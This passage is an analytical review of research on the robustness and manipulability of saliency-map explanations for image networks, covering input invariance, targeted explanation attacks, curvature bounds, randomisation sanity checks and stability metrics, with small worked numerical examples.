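| Gradient times input | (2, −1) | (2, −4) |

According to gradient times input, the second feature used to matter half as much as the first and now matters twice as much. The network still computes the same output in the same way.

Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable explanation method must satisfy **input invariance**, meaning that it should mirror the network's sensitivity to transformations of the input. If a transformation doesn't affect the network, it shouldn't change the map.

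Sundararajan and colleagues had already proposed a similar requirement, that two networks that compute the same function should get the same map. It doesn't apply to the original and shifted networks, which generally give different outputs for the same input and agree only when each gets the picture in its own encoding. Gradient times input therefore meets the older requirement but fails input invariance.

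### Which methods passed

Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on the 0-to-1 encoding, then made a second network for the −1-to-0 encoding by correcting the first network's biases. Both classified 98.3% of the pictures correctly. They also tried shifts that vary by pixel, one in the shape of a checkered box and one in the shape of a cat.

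| Explanation method | Every pixel shifted by −1 | Shift in the shape of a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Same map | Same map (follows from the algebra) |
| Gradient times input | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Map changes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, reference point of zeros | Map changes | Map changes |
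| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution reference point | Same map | Same map |

PatternNet works backwards through the network like the gradient, but replaces the weights with patterns learned from the training data. These patterns estimate the part of the input that each unit responds to. Like the gradient and guided backpropagation, PatternNet passes because it doesn't multiply by the input and the correction doesn't change the weights or the units' activations.

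Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so shifting the input changes the map directly. In MNIST's usual encoding, the black background is 0, so it gets a score of zero regardless of how the network uses it. In the shifted encoding, the brightest strokes of the digit are 0, so they get a score of zero instead.

The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline. An input of zeros is a black picture in the original encoding and a white one in the shifted encoding, so the method compares the digit with a different picture in each. Kindermans and colleagues defined the black baseline as the lowest pixel value in the data. This baseline follows a shift that changes every pixel by the same amount, but not one that varies across pixels to form a picture. In the worked example, if both features originally run from 0 to 1, the lowest value after the shift is still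 0, so the baseline stays at (0, 0) and integrated gradients gives (2, −4).

Moving the baseline to (0, 3) would restore (2, −1). Integrated gradients gives the same map under any constant shift if the user also adds the shift to the baseline, because the distance from the baseline and the gradients along the path are then unchanged. So this failure comes largely from not shifting the baseline with the input. Kindermans and colleagues similarly suggest normalising the data to remove the shift before computing the map, but they warn that this won't help with every transformation.

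Keeping track of the baseline matters in practice, since a poor one can go unnoticed. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines for integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet pictures, using a quality score called DiffID, for which higher is better. The score was 0.16 with zeros (the default in that comparison), 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the picture.

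SmoothGrad averages a method's maps over noisy copies of the input, and it behaved like the method it averaged. It passed when that method was the gradient and failed when it was gradient times input.

### How much a pass is worth

Of the methods that divide the output among the pixels, only PatternAttribution passed with every shift. It measures how the data vary around their average, and a constant shift changes the average but not the variation. Kindermans and several of his co-authors had themselves introduced PatternAttribution, along with PatternNet, earlier that year.

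Passing the test doesn't show that a map is faithful to the network, because a method that returned the same picture for every input would also pass the test as run. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a less extreme version of this problem. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting from the last layer, and found that the maps from PatternAttribution, guided backpropagation and Deep Taylor decomposition, among others, didn't depend on the weights of the later layers, even though those layers decide the label. In one example, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation produced practically identical maps for the labels "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture.

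Failing this test may also be a less serious problem than it seems. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, point out that a saliency map has too few numbers to describe even a weighted sum. A sum over two features has two weights and a bias, but the map has only two scores. In the worked example, the gradient times input scores add up to 1 before the shift and −2 after it, and the difference of 3 is the new bias. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore propose scoring the biases as well.

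They also prove that, in general, no saliency map for a network made of linear pieces can both account for the whole output and stay the same while the input moves within one piece. Their example is a function equal to $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the scores (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The higher score moves from the second feature to the first, although both points are in the piece where the output is three times as sensitive to the first feature.

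Integrated gradients passes the constant-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues if its baseline shifts with the input, and its attributions still add up to the whole change in output from the baseline. Srinivas and Fleuret are therefore too pessimistic about constant shifts when they conclude that failures like those Kindermans and colleagues found may be unavoidable.

If the two networks had different weights but identical predictions for every input, their gradients with respect to the input would still be the same, because these depend only on the function that a network computes. Kindermans and colleagues write that the gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet would fail in this case, which is wrong for the plain gradient. Kim (2026) makes this point about input gradients in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, a study of gradients with respect to the weights, which engineers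 use to decide which parts of a network to remove.

That quantity does depend on how the function is written. In a transformer's attention heads, the units that relate one part of the input to another, doubling one weight matrix and halving its partner leaves every output unchanged but halves one gradient and doubles the other. Kim rescaled a language model's heads in this way, then removed the 22 heads ranked lowest by gradient from each version. The two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model got 94.84% of a sentiment test right, and the other got 50.92%.

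### Drawing the cat

The shift in the shape of a cat turns the weakness of gradient times input into a way to write a message. Kindermans and colleagues chose a digit $x$ and a map $\hat{s}$ that they wanted for it, and solved for the shift:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f_1(x) / \partial x} - x$$

Here $f_1$ is the original network and the division is pixel by pixel. Multiplying the gradient by the shifted input $x + m$ gives exactly $\hat{s}$. In the worked example, suppose the attacker wants the scores (0, 3) instead of (2, −1). The formula gives $m = (0/2 - 1,\; 3/(-1) - 1) = (-1, -4)$, so the input becomes (0, −3). The corrected bias is −2 and the output is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, as before.

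For the digit, they limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 at each pixel, because otherwise the map would have shown the cat and no digit. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, integrated gradients with either baseline, and Deep Taylor decomposition with a reference point of zeros. PatternAttribution's map showed no cat. The formula targets only gradient times input, but the other methods that failed also multiply by the input or by its distance from a reference point.

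A shift of 0.3 is about 77 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, nearly ten times the largest change that Ghorbani and colleagues plotted for ImageNet. Kindermans and colleagues say that a person who looked at the map would catch the trick. They worry more about audio and language models, where a person can't easily see that an explanation is wrong.

### Giving a dog the map of a cat

Dombrowski and colleagues left the network alone. Let $h(x)$ be the saliency map of a picture, $g(x)$ the network's output and $h^t$ the map that the attacker wants. They searched for an altered picture $x_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises

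$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t \big\rVert^2 + \gamma\, \big\lVert g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x) \big\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the map approaches the target. The second grows if the output for any class moves away from its original value, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this penalty. With $\gamma = 0$, the attacker would accept any change in the prediction that improved the map. If $\gamma$ were very large, the penalty would rule out almost every step that changed the output, and the map might never reach the target.

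The second term makes this search stricter than the loop of Ghorbani and colleagues, which checked only the label, and only at the end. The evidence from Dombrowski and colleagues is therefore less open to the objection in *Rethinking Robustness* that tests of explanations have largely ignored differences in the network's output.

In another respect, Dombrowski and colleagues' method is looser, because it sets no bound $\varepsilon$ on the change to the photograph. The attacker only keeps the pixel values valid after each step, and the loss doesn't penalise a large change. The change probably stays small because the search starts from the original photograph and takes small steps, but they had to check its size afterwards. Like Ghorbani and colleagues, they ran the search on a softplus copy of the network and tested the finished picture on the original network.

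The main experiment used VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet, and six explanation methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution. The researchers tested the attack on 100 randomly selected photographs for each method. In each run, they drew two photographs, computed the map of one as the target, and altered the other so that its map would match. They describe the search as a few thousand steps of gradient descent, but their supplement lists fewer for this network, with 500 steps for integrated gradients and 1,500 for the other methods.

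All the altered photographs kept their labels. For every method, the median change in the output was of the order of 0.001, measured as the length of the difference between the two lists of class probabilities. If only two classes are involved, a change of this size means one probability falls by about 0.0007 and the other rises by the same amount. The maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals, on all three of the team's measures (structural similarity, Pearson correlation and mean squared difference). The paper shows these similarities as plots, and the team made the results of all the runs available.

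These results also show that a method can satisfy input invariance and still be manipulated. The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution all passed the input invariance test with constant shifts, but all three were vulnerable to this attack. The test compares two networks whose units behave identically after the correction. Dombrowski and colleagues instead moved the input to a nearby point where the output is almost the same but the map is different. They explain the change in the map by the curvature of the network's output.

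### How far the result reaches

In the reviews that the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper, one reviewer questioned its originality because Ghorbani and colleagues had already introduced a targeted attack. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the team's reply. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the earlier attacks as untargeted, which is true of the 2017 workshop version of Ghorbani and colleagues' paper but not of the later version. The new attack is still more specific, because its loss specifies the score of every pixel, while Ghorbani and colleagues rewarded any map with high scores inside a region.

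Another reviewer noted that the attack works only on differentiable explanation methods. This excludes methods such as LIME, which fits its own model to many of the network's outputs.

Dombrowski and colleagues report comparable results on three other networks, ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and success on CIFAR-10 images. However, the comparison between networks covered only the gradient map, and the CIFAR-10 test covered only layer-wise relevance propagation, with two examples shown. These results make it unlikely that the problem is limited to VGG-16, but they don't show that all six methods are equally easy to control on every network.

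According to the abstract, an attacker can manipulate explanations "arbitrarily". The experiments support this for targets taken from other photographs, and for one that spells out "this explanation was manipulated". Sarpong and Commey overstate the work of Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues when they say it lets an attacker make the change in the map arbitrarily large. Both teams make the scores in each map add up to 1 when comparing maps, which limits how far apart two maps can be. Sarpong and Commey also list Grad-CAM among the methods attacked, but it isn't one of the six that Dombrowski and colleagues tested.

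The networks in these experiments all date from the 2010s. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, can be manipulated toward a chosen target in the same way without changing the model's predictions. The paper describes this as the first systematic demonstration for CLIP.

### What each attack requires in a deployed system

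Suppose a hospital buys a network that diagnoses scans and shows a saliency map with each diagnosis. A patient or hacker who can only submit scans can't use the method of Kindermans and colleagues, because it also requires correcting the network's bias. In the worked example, adding (0, 3) to the input without this correction would change the output from 1 to −2.

The supplier could use it, because the supplier controls both the preparation of the data and the first layer. The altered system would give the same diagnosis for every scan as the unaltered one, so no test of its accuracy could expose the change. The same thing could happen by accident if an engineer changed the encoding and corrected the biases but forgot to adjust the baseline. Kindermans and colleagues therefore prove that correct predictions don't guarantee that a system's maps are reliable, even when nobody has tampered with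 an individual scan. The hospital could protect itself against this problem by checking how the supplier encodes the scans and which baseline the explanation method uses.

Those checks wouldn't stop the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues, which works on a network the supplier hasn't tampered with. The attacker needs the network's weights and a way to alter the scan before the system processes it, and must run a new search for each scan. The altered scan produces the map the attacker chose, with an almost unchanged diagnosis. This proves that a map from an untampered network can mislead users about the original scan, and that the label and confidence may not reveal the attack.

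Neither study tested whether the maps would fool anyone. A doctor would question a map that looked like a drawing of a cat, and would probably question one whose bright areas matched a different patient's anatomy. To mislead the doctor, an attacker would have to choose a target map that made sense for the scan. Dombrowski and colleagues took most of their targets from randomly chosen photographs.

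## Why can the explanation change when the prediction does not, and what is at fault?

The function $g(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the larger of its two inputs, is enough to show the effect. For positive inputs, a network with two ReLUs computes it exactly:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

| | Input (1.00, 0.99) | Input (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
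| Output | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |

Each feature has changed by 0.01, less than three steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The output is the same, but all the attribution has shifted from one feature to the other. The top-1 intersection is zero and the rank correlation is −1.

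The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ causes the flip. When $x_1$ is larger, the unit is on and adds (1, −1) to the other unit's gradient of (0, 1), which gives (1, 0). When $x_2$ is larger, the unit is off and only (0, 1) remains. The unit's output is zero at the switch, so the network's output changes continuously while its gradient, which the map displays, jumps between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path, but this does not soften the flip here because $x_1$ is the larger feature at every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99), so every gradient in the average is (1, 0). In a real image network, the path usually crosses many creases, and averaging helps somewhat.

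### Why one hidden unit is not enough

Ghorbani and colleagues explain their attack with the Hessian, the matrix $H$ of the score's second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ measures how much the gradient for feature $i$ changes when feature $j$ changes. A small step $\delta$ therefore changes the whole gradient by about

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

For a linear model, $S = w^\top x$, the gradient is $w$ at every input, so the Hessian $H$ is zero and no change to the input can alter the gradient map. An attack on the gradient map therefore requires some nonlinearity. In a ReLU network, $H$ is zero everywhere except at the creases where the network's linear pieces meet, so an argument based on $H$ applies directly only to smooth networks, such as the softplus copy that the attacker uses.

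Their simplest nonlinear example is a single weighted sum followed by a smooth function $g$, so that $S = g(w^\top x)$. The gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, and a step $\delta$ changes each feature's score, relative to its original size, by

$$\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top \delta$$

An attacker who can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$ maximizes $w^\top \delta$ by choosing $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(w)$. The maximum is $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of $w$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This norm can grow with the number of features even if the Euclidean length of $w$ stays at 1. With $d$ equal weights it is $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that larger inputs tend to be more fragile, which agrees with their finding that CIFAR-10 maps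 were harder to change than ImageNet maps.

The argument assumes that $g'$ and $g''$ don't grow with the number of features, which Ghorbani and colleagues justify by saying that inputs generally have a fixed Euclidean length. Taken literally, a fixed length would cancel the effect, because typical pixel values would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, and a perturbation bound set as a share of the pixel range would shrink with them. The argument works better if the pixels keep their range and the weights have mixed signs. The terms of $w^\top x$ then largely cancel, while the attacker chooses $\delta$ so that the terms of $w^\top \delta$ all have the same sign.

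A more serious problem with the example is that the attack multiplies the whole map by one number, because the formula for the relative change is the same for every feature. If $w = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the attack halves $g'$ from 1 to 0.5, the gradient goes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.3). Dividing each map by its total gives (0.57, 0.43) both times. Since Ghorbani and colleagues compare only relative importance, the attack has no more effect on their example than on the linear model. They do acknowledge another limitation, that the step that changes this gradient fastest also changes the prediction fastest.

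To change the relative scores, the attacker needs several hidden units with different weights:

$$S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j^\top x), \qquad H\delta = \sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j^\top x)\,(w_j^\top \delta)\, w_j$$

Each unit contributes its own pattern $w_j$ to the map, and a step can strengthen one pattern while weakening another. The max function is an example with one pattern, which switches on and off.

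Ghorbani and colleagues analyse this two-layer network in an appendix, for the case where the patterns are at right angles. The gradient then changes fastest along the pattern of a single unit, the one with the largest $|v_j\, g''(w_j^\top x)| \cdot \lVert w_j \rVert^2$. The score changes fastest along the gradient, which mixes the patterns of all the units. If $h$ units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is $1/\sqrt{h}$, so the angle is 45 degrees for two units and 84 degrees for a hundred. An attacker can therefore change one unit's part of the map a lot with little effect on the score. Under the paper's assumptions, the two directions differ whenever more than one unit contributes, even if $g' = g''$, although Ghorbani and colleagues state that they are parallel in that case.

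Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on the trained softplus version of their small network by measuring the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They present the angles as a histogram and describe the directions as orthogonal. They report the same for influence functions on their 200 flower pictures. However, CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 features, and in a space that large, two directions drawn at random lie within about two degrees of a right angle 95% of the time. The measurement supports the claim that an attacker can change the map without disturbing the prediction, but it would look much the same if the two directions were unrelated.

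### The curvature of the surface of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the inputs that give a network the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to a contour line. An attack on the explanation moves the image along the surface to a point where the surface, and therefore the gradient, faces a different direction.

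For the max function, the points with output 1 form a corner. One side is the vertical line $x_1 = 1$, where the gradient is (1, 0), and the other is the horizontal line $x_2 = 1$, where the gradient is (0, 1). The two inputs in the example lie on either side of the corner.

The geometry also explains why the single-unit example is immune. Its surfaces of equal output are flat, because $g(w^\top x)$ stays the same whenever $w^\top x$ does, so the perpendicular points the same way everywhere. The Hessian isn't zero, but it changes the gradient only on steps that leave the surface. In their supplement, Dombrowski and colleagues show that the curvature is the Hessian restricted to steps along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. The curvature is therefore a better guide to how vulnerable an explanation is than the Hessian alone.

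Their main theorem concerns networks that use softplus with an adjustable sharpness $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer this function comes to a ReLU. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output, the theorem states that

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

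The map $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, so the left side is 0 if the two maps are identical, about 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. The largest principal curvature, $\lambda_{\max}$, is how much the surface turns per unit of distance in the direction where it bends most. A circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$. The geodesic distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs.

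According to the proof, the constant $C$ grows with the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices and with $1/c$, where $c$ is a lower limit on the length of the gradient near $p$. The bound is therefore weakest where the score is almost flat, because a tiny change is enough to alter the direction of a tiny gradient.

Dombrowski and colleagues draw two lessons from the theorem. First, the path between two pictures along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between them, so pictures that look alike can still have very different maps. Second, lowering $\beta$ limits how much the map can change, which is the basis of their proposed smoothing defence.

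A smoothed max function, $x_2 + \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1 - x_2)$, shows how the bound behaves. Its output is the same at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) for any $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Map at (1.00, 0.99) | Map at (0.99, 1.00) | Change in the map | Bound from the curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.71, 0.70) | (0.70, 0.71) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | (0.94, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.94) | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.41 | 13 |

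For a smooth function, the bound is almost exact. At $\beta = 1{,}000$ it is useless because it exceeds 2, the most that two maps of length 1 can differ. A ReLU corresponds to infinite $\beta$, so the theorem covers the softplus copies that Dombrowski and colleagues used to compute their attack, but not the ReLU networks they fooled.

The bound also covers only the normalised gradient. The attack worked on five other explanation methods, and Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar theory to hold for the ones that propagate relevance through the layers, but they left this for future work. An upper bound can't prove that the surfaces of a trained network bend sharply, so they infer the sharp bends from the success of their attack. The second half of the bound could also be far too loose for a deep network. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar bound by multiplying the sizes of the weight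 matrices, and they warn that such bounds are rarely tight.

### Is the map right and the network fragile?

Both explanations attribute the change to the function that the network computes. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore argue that their attack doesn't show that explanation methods are broken. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity to tiny changes at one input, both before and after the attack, and the maps differ because the network is fragile.

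This is true of the max function. A tiny change in $x_2$ has no effect on the output at (1.00, 0.99), and a tiny change in $x_1$ has no effect at (0.99, 1.00).

But it is odd to call the max function fragile, because its output is stable and only its gradient is unstable. If neither input changes by more than 0.01, the output can't change by more than 0.01 either. A fire alarm that responds to the hotter of two sensors computes this function. Its gradient flips when the other sensor becomes the hotter one, but nobody would want to repair the alarm for that reason.

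This is usually expressed with a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. The max function has such a constant, but its gradient does not. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) uses this distinction to separate two families of explanation methods. Gradient-based methods are stable only if the network's gradient has a Lipschitz constant. Methods that remove features and record how the output changes, such as SHAP, are stable if the network itself has one.

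The max function shows the difference, with 0 standing for an absent feature. At (1.00, 0.99), adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1.00, and adding it second raises the output from 0.99 to 1.00. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of these two increases, 1.00 and 0.01, which is 0.505. For $x_2$, the increases are 0.99 and 0, so its Shapley value is 0.495. At (0.99, 1.00) the two values swap, so each changes by only 0.01, whereas the gradient scores changed by 1.

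The network and the two inputs are the same in both calculations, so the network can't be solely responsible for the flip in the gradient map. Removing features doesn't guarantee a sensible map either. If the user covers one feature at a time, the scores are (0.01, 0) for the first input and (0, 0.01) for the second. Each score changes by only 0.01, but dividing each map by its total turns this into a complete reversal.

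If the network is partly at fault, then training it differently should make its maps more stable. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) distinguishes between the stability of the label and the stability of the map near a given input, and cites earlier work in which some training procedures designed to stabilise the label also stabilised the map. Adversarial training is a well-known procedure of this kind, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found that adversarially trained networks had more stable maps on small datasets, but that the advantage disappeared on larger ones. So the network affects how stable the maps are, but making its labels harder to change doesn't reliably stabilise its maps.

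### Maps that barely depend on the network

If saliency maps simply showed what the network does, they should change completely when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some maps hardly changed. Attackers exploit the opposite failure, in which the map changes but the output doesn't.

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input in 17 stages until nothing learned was left. They compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on small networks for handwritten digits and for Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

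In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, leaving nothing meaningful to learn, and trained small networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new pictures these networks did no better than guessing. If an explanation method produced the same maps for a network trained on shuffled diagnoses as for one trained on real diagnoses, a doctor could not learn anything from those maps about how a scan relates to a diagnosis.

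The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. The map from guided backpropagation also still highlighted most of the digit when the network had been trained with shuffled labels.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores when they compared the maps. When they used only the size of each score, the rank correlation with the original map remained high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomisation. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights.

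Multiplying by the input accounts for this. Suppose three pixels have the values (0, 0.1, 1). One network has the gradient (5, −2, 3) and another has (−1, 4, −2). The products are (0, −0.2, 3) and (0, 0.4, −2). Two of the signs differ, but both maps rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value, and this order comes from the picture. The effect is strongest for pictures such as handwritten digits, where most of the background is exactly zero.

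Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues traced one cause in a network with a single layer of 3-by-3 filters. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In an even area they are either all on or all off, while at an edge some are on and others off, so the edge shows up in the map even when the filter is random. A viewer may then mistake a crisp outline of a bird for evidence that the network has recognised the bird.

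This finding casts doubt on a result from the first attack, in which Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest of their three methods to attack. They used the absolute values of the scores. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the absolute-value map kept much of its structure even when the network's weights were random. Some of the method's resistance may therefore come from the photograph, which a change of 8 steps per pixel barely alters. The photograph can't be the whole reason, because DeepLIFT also multiplies by the input's difference from a reference and was easier to attack.

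A saliency method can be manipulated even if its maps barely depend on the network's weights. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a trained and a random network, yet Dombrowski and colleagues could make it produce the map of a different photograph. The gradient was also easy to manipulate, although it passed both randomisation tests. Randomisation tests and manipulation tests therefore measure different things, and users need a method that passes both kinds.

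Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks, not as a final judgment of those methods. A map that ignores the weights may still reveal something about the network's architecture, because even an untrained image network processes pictures in a structured way. They also say there is no settled measure of how similar two maps look to a person.

Sarpong and Commey offer a way to reconcile this with the defence by Ghorbani and colleagues. They argue that an explanation method fails when people use it to answer a question it wasn't designed for. The gradient shows which pixels would affect the score if they changed by a tiny amount. A doctor planning a biopsy wants to know which parts of the image led to the diagnosis. At (1.00, 0.99), a sensible answer to that kind of question is that both features support the output about equally, and Shapley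 values come close to this. The gradient map is correct, but the doctor would be wrong to rely on it. The defence by Ghorbani and colleagues therefore works for an engineer who wants to know the network's local sensitivity, but much less well for the medical user they had in mind.

### Scores that penalise small shifts

The Shapley values for the max function changed by only 0.01, but the order of the two features reversed, so the rank correlation is −1, as it is for the gradient. The most common measures of an attack's success can't distinguish a harmless change like this from a complete transfer of credit.

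Kamath and colleagues criticise these measures for comparing maps pixel by pixel, so that even a shift of one or two pixels counts as a loss. In their flower examples, the top-$k$ attack reduced the intersection to between 0.04 and 0.45, although the bright pixels were still on the flower. They report that random noise can look as strong as the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues under the existing measures.

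Their alternative, called LENS (for locality-sensitive), also gives credit for near misses. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ highest-scored pixels before the attack and $T_k$ the $k$ highest afterwards. $N_w$ enlarges a set of pixels by adding every pixel within $w$ steps, so that for $w = 1$ each pixel becomes a 3-by-3 square. Kamath and colleagues then calculate

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k}$$

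Precision is the share of the old top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an old one nearby. For rank correlation, Kamath and colleagues first average the scores over each square. They also propose choosing top pixels spread across the picture, because the highest scores often cluster in one part of an object even when several parts matter.

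For one flower picture, with integrated gradients and $k = 1{,}000$, the measures gave these results after the same attack:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Top-$k$ intersection | 0.14 |
| LENS with 3-by-3 squares | recall 0.25, precision 0.37 |
| LENS with 5-by-5 squares | recall 0.40, precision 0.62 |

With $k = 100$, the average top-$k$ intersection after the attack was near 40% on handwritten digits and Fashion MNIST, while the precision with 3-by-3 squares was above 90%. This was despite a generous perturbation bound of 30% of the pixel range for the digits and 10% for the clothing. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the attack made mostly local changes on these datasets.

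Part of this increase is automatic, because Kamath and colleagues prove that a larger square can never lower the score. It also raises the score of unrelated maps. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If two maps each scattered their top 100 at random, the top-100 intersection would be about 13%, but roughly 70% of one map's top pixels would lie within one step of the other's. Real maps don't scatter their top pixels at random, so this isn't the exact baseline for the experiment. Still, 90% precision on such small pictures is less reassuring than it sounds.

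This objection doesn't apply to some of Ghorbani and colleagues' other evidence. Moving every bright spot by one pixel moves a map's centre of mass by only one pixel, but their mass-centre attack moved it much further than noise did. Their targeted attack moved the focus from a truck to a cloud. Dombrowski and colleagues measured success by how closely the manipulated map matched the map of another photograph, and slightly shifting the original map wouldn't produce such a match. The objection mostly weakens claims that rest only on a low top-$k$ intersection, including the overlap of less than 30% under random noise.

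How much a local shift in the bright area matters depends on the user. Someone who only wants to know whether the network relied on the flower or the background can ignore it. A doctor might need to know which part of the tissue the network relied on, so even a shift within the tissue could matter.

### When do two inputs count as similar?

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness*, question the choice of inputs in the usual tests, which is based on the assumption that the network treats a slightly changed picture as the same picture. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the altered copies when random noise of up to 5% of the pixel range was added, and 85% when the noise was up to 6%. If the network treats two pictures as different, their maps should differ too, and a test that counts this difference against the explanation method is measuring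 the network instead.

They therefore call two inputs similar only if they are close together and the network gives the predicted class nearly the same score for both:

$$\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2 \le \rho \quad \text{and} \quad |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta$$

$F_y$ is the score before conversion into probabilities. Output similarity-based robustness (OSR) is the average distance between the original input's map and the maps of similar inputs, so lower is better.

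To find similar inputs, Kiourti and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network for each picture. In this method, one network generates pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which here were about 1,500 copies of the same picture. Training took 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

They then compared eight explanation methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset they used a well-trained network and one that they had stopped training after one or two passes through the data. The accuracies were 99% and 69% for the digits, 84% and 57% for CIFAR-10, and 95% and 77% for the X-rays. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks. The order changed under sensitivity, an older measure of the largest difference between the map of an input and those of nearby training examples. Integrated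 gradients ranked last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the other, and guided backpropagation moved from third place to last on the X-rays.

Kiourti and colleagues take the constant ranking as a sign that OSR measures the explanation method and not the network. This inference is weak because nobody knows whether the true ranking should be the same for both networks. A measure that ignored the network would also give a constant ranking, and Adebayo and colleagues showed why ignoring the network would be a defect.

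The definition of a similar output is also loose. The experiments used $\delta = 5$. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's score divides its odds by about 148, so a probability of 99% becomes 40%. The formula for training the generator makes this worse. As printed, it penalises only pictures whose score has fallen by less than $\delta$, which pushes the generated pictures away from the original output.

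The attack by Dombrowski and colleagues changed the class probabilities by only about 0.001, so differences in output can hardly justify the differences in the maps. Ghorbani and colleagues required only that the label stay the same, but they report that the network's confidence didn't change significantly either.

Kiourti and colleagues say they are the first to define similar inputs for such tests by what the network treats as similar. However, *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) had already proposed a measure that takes the output into account. It is one of three ratios, which divide the relative change in the explanation by the change in the input, the network's internal representation and its output, respectively. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) still lists all three among the standard measures of stability.

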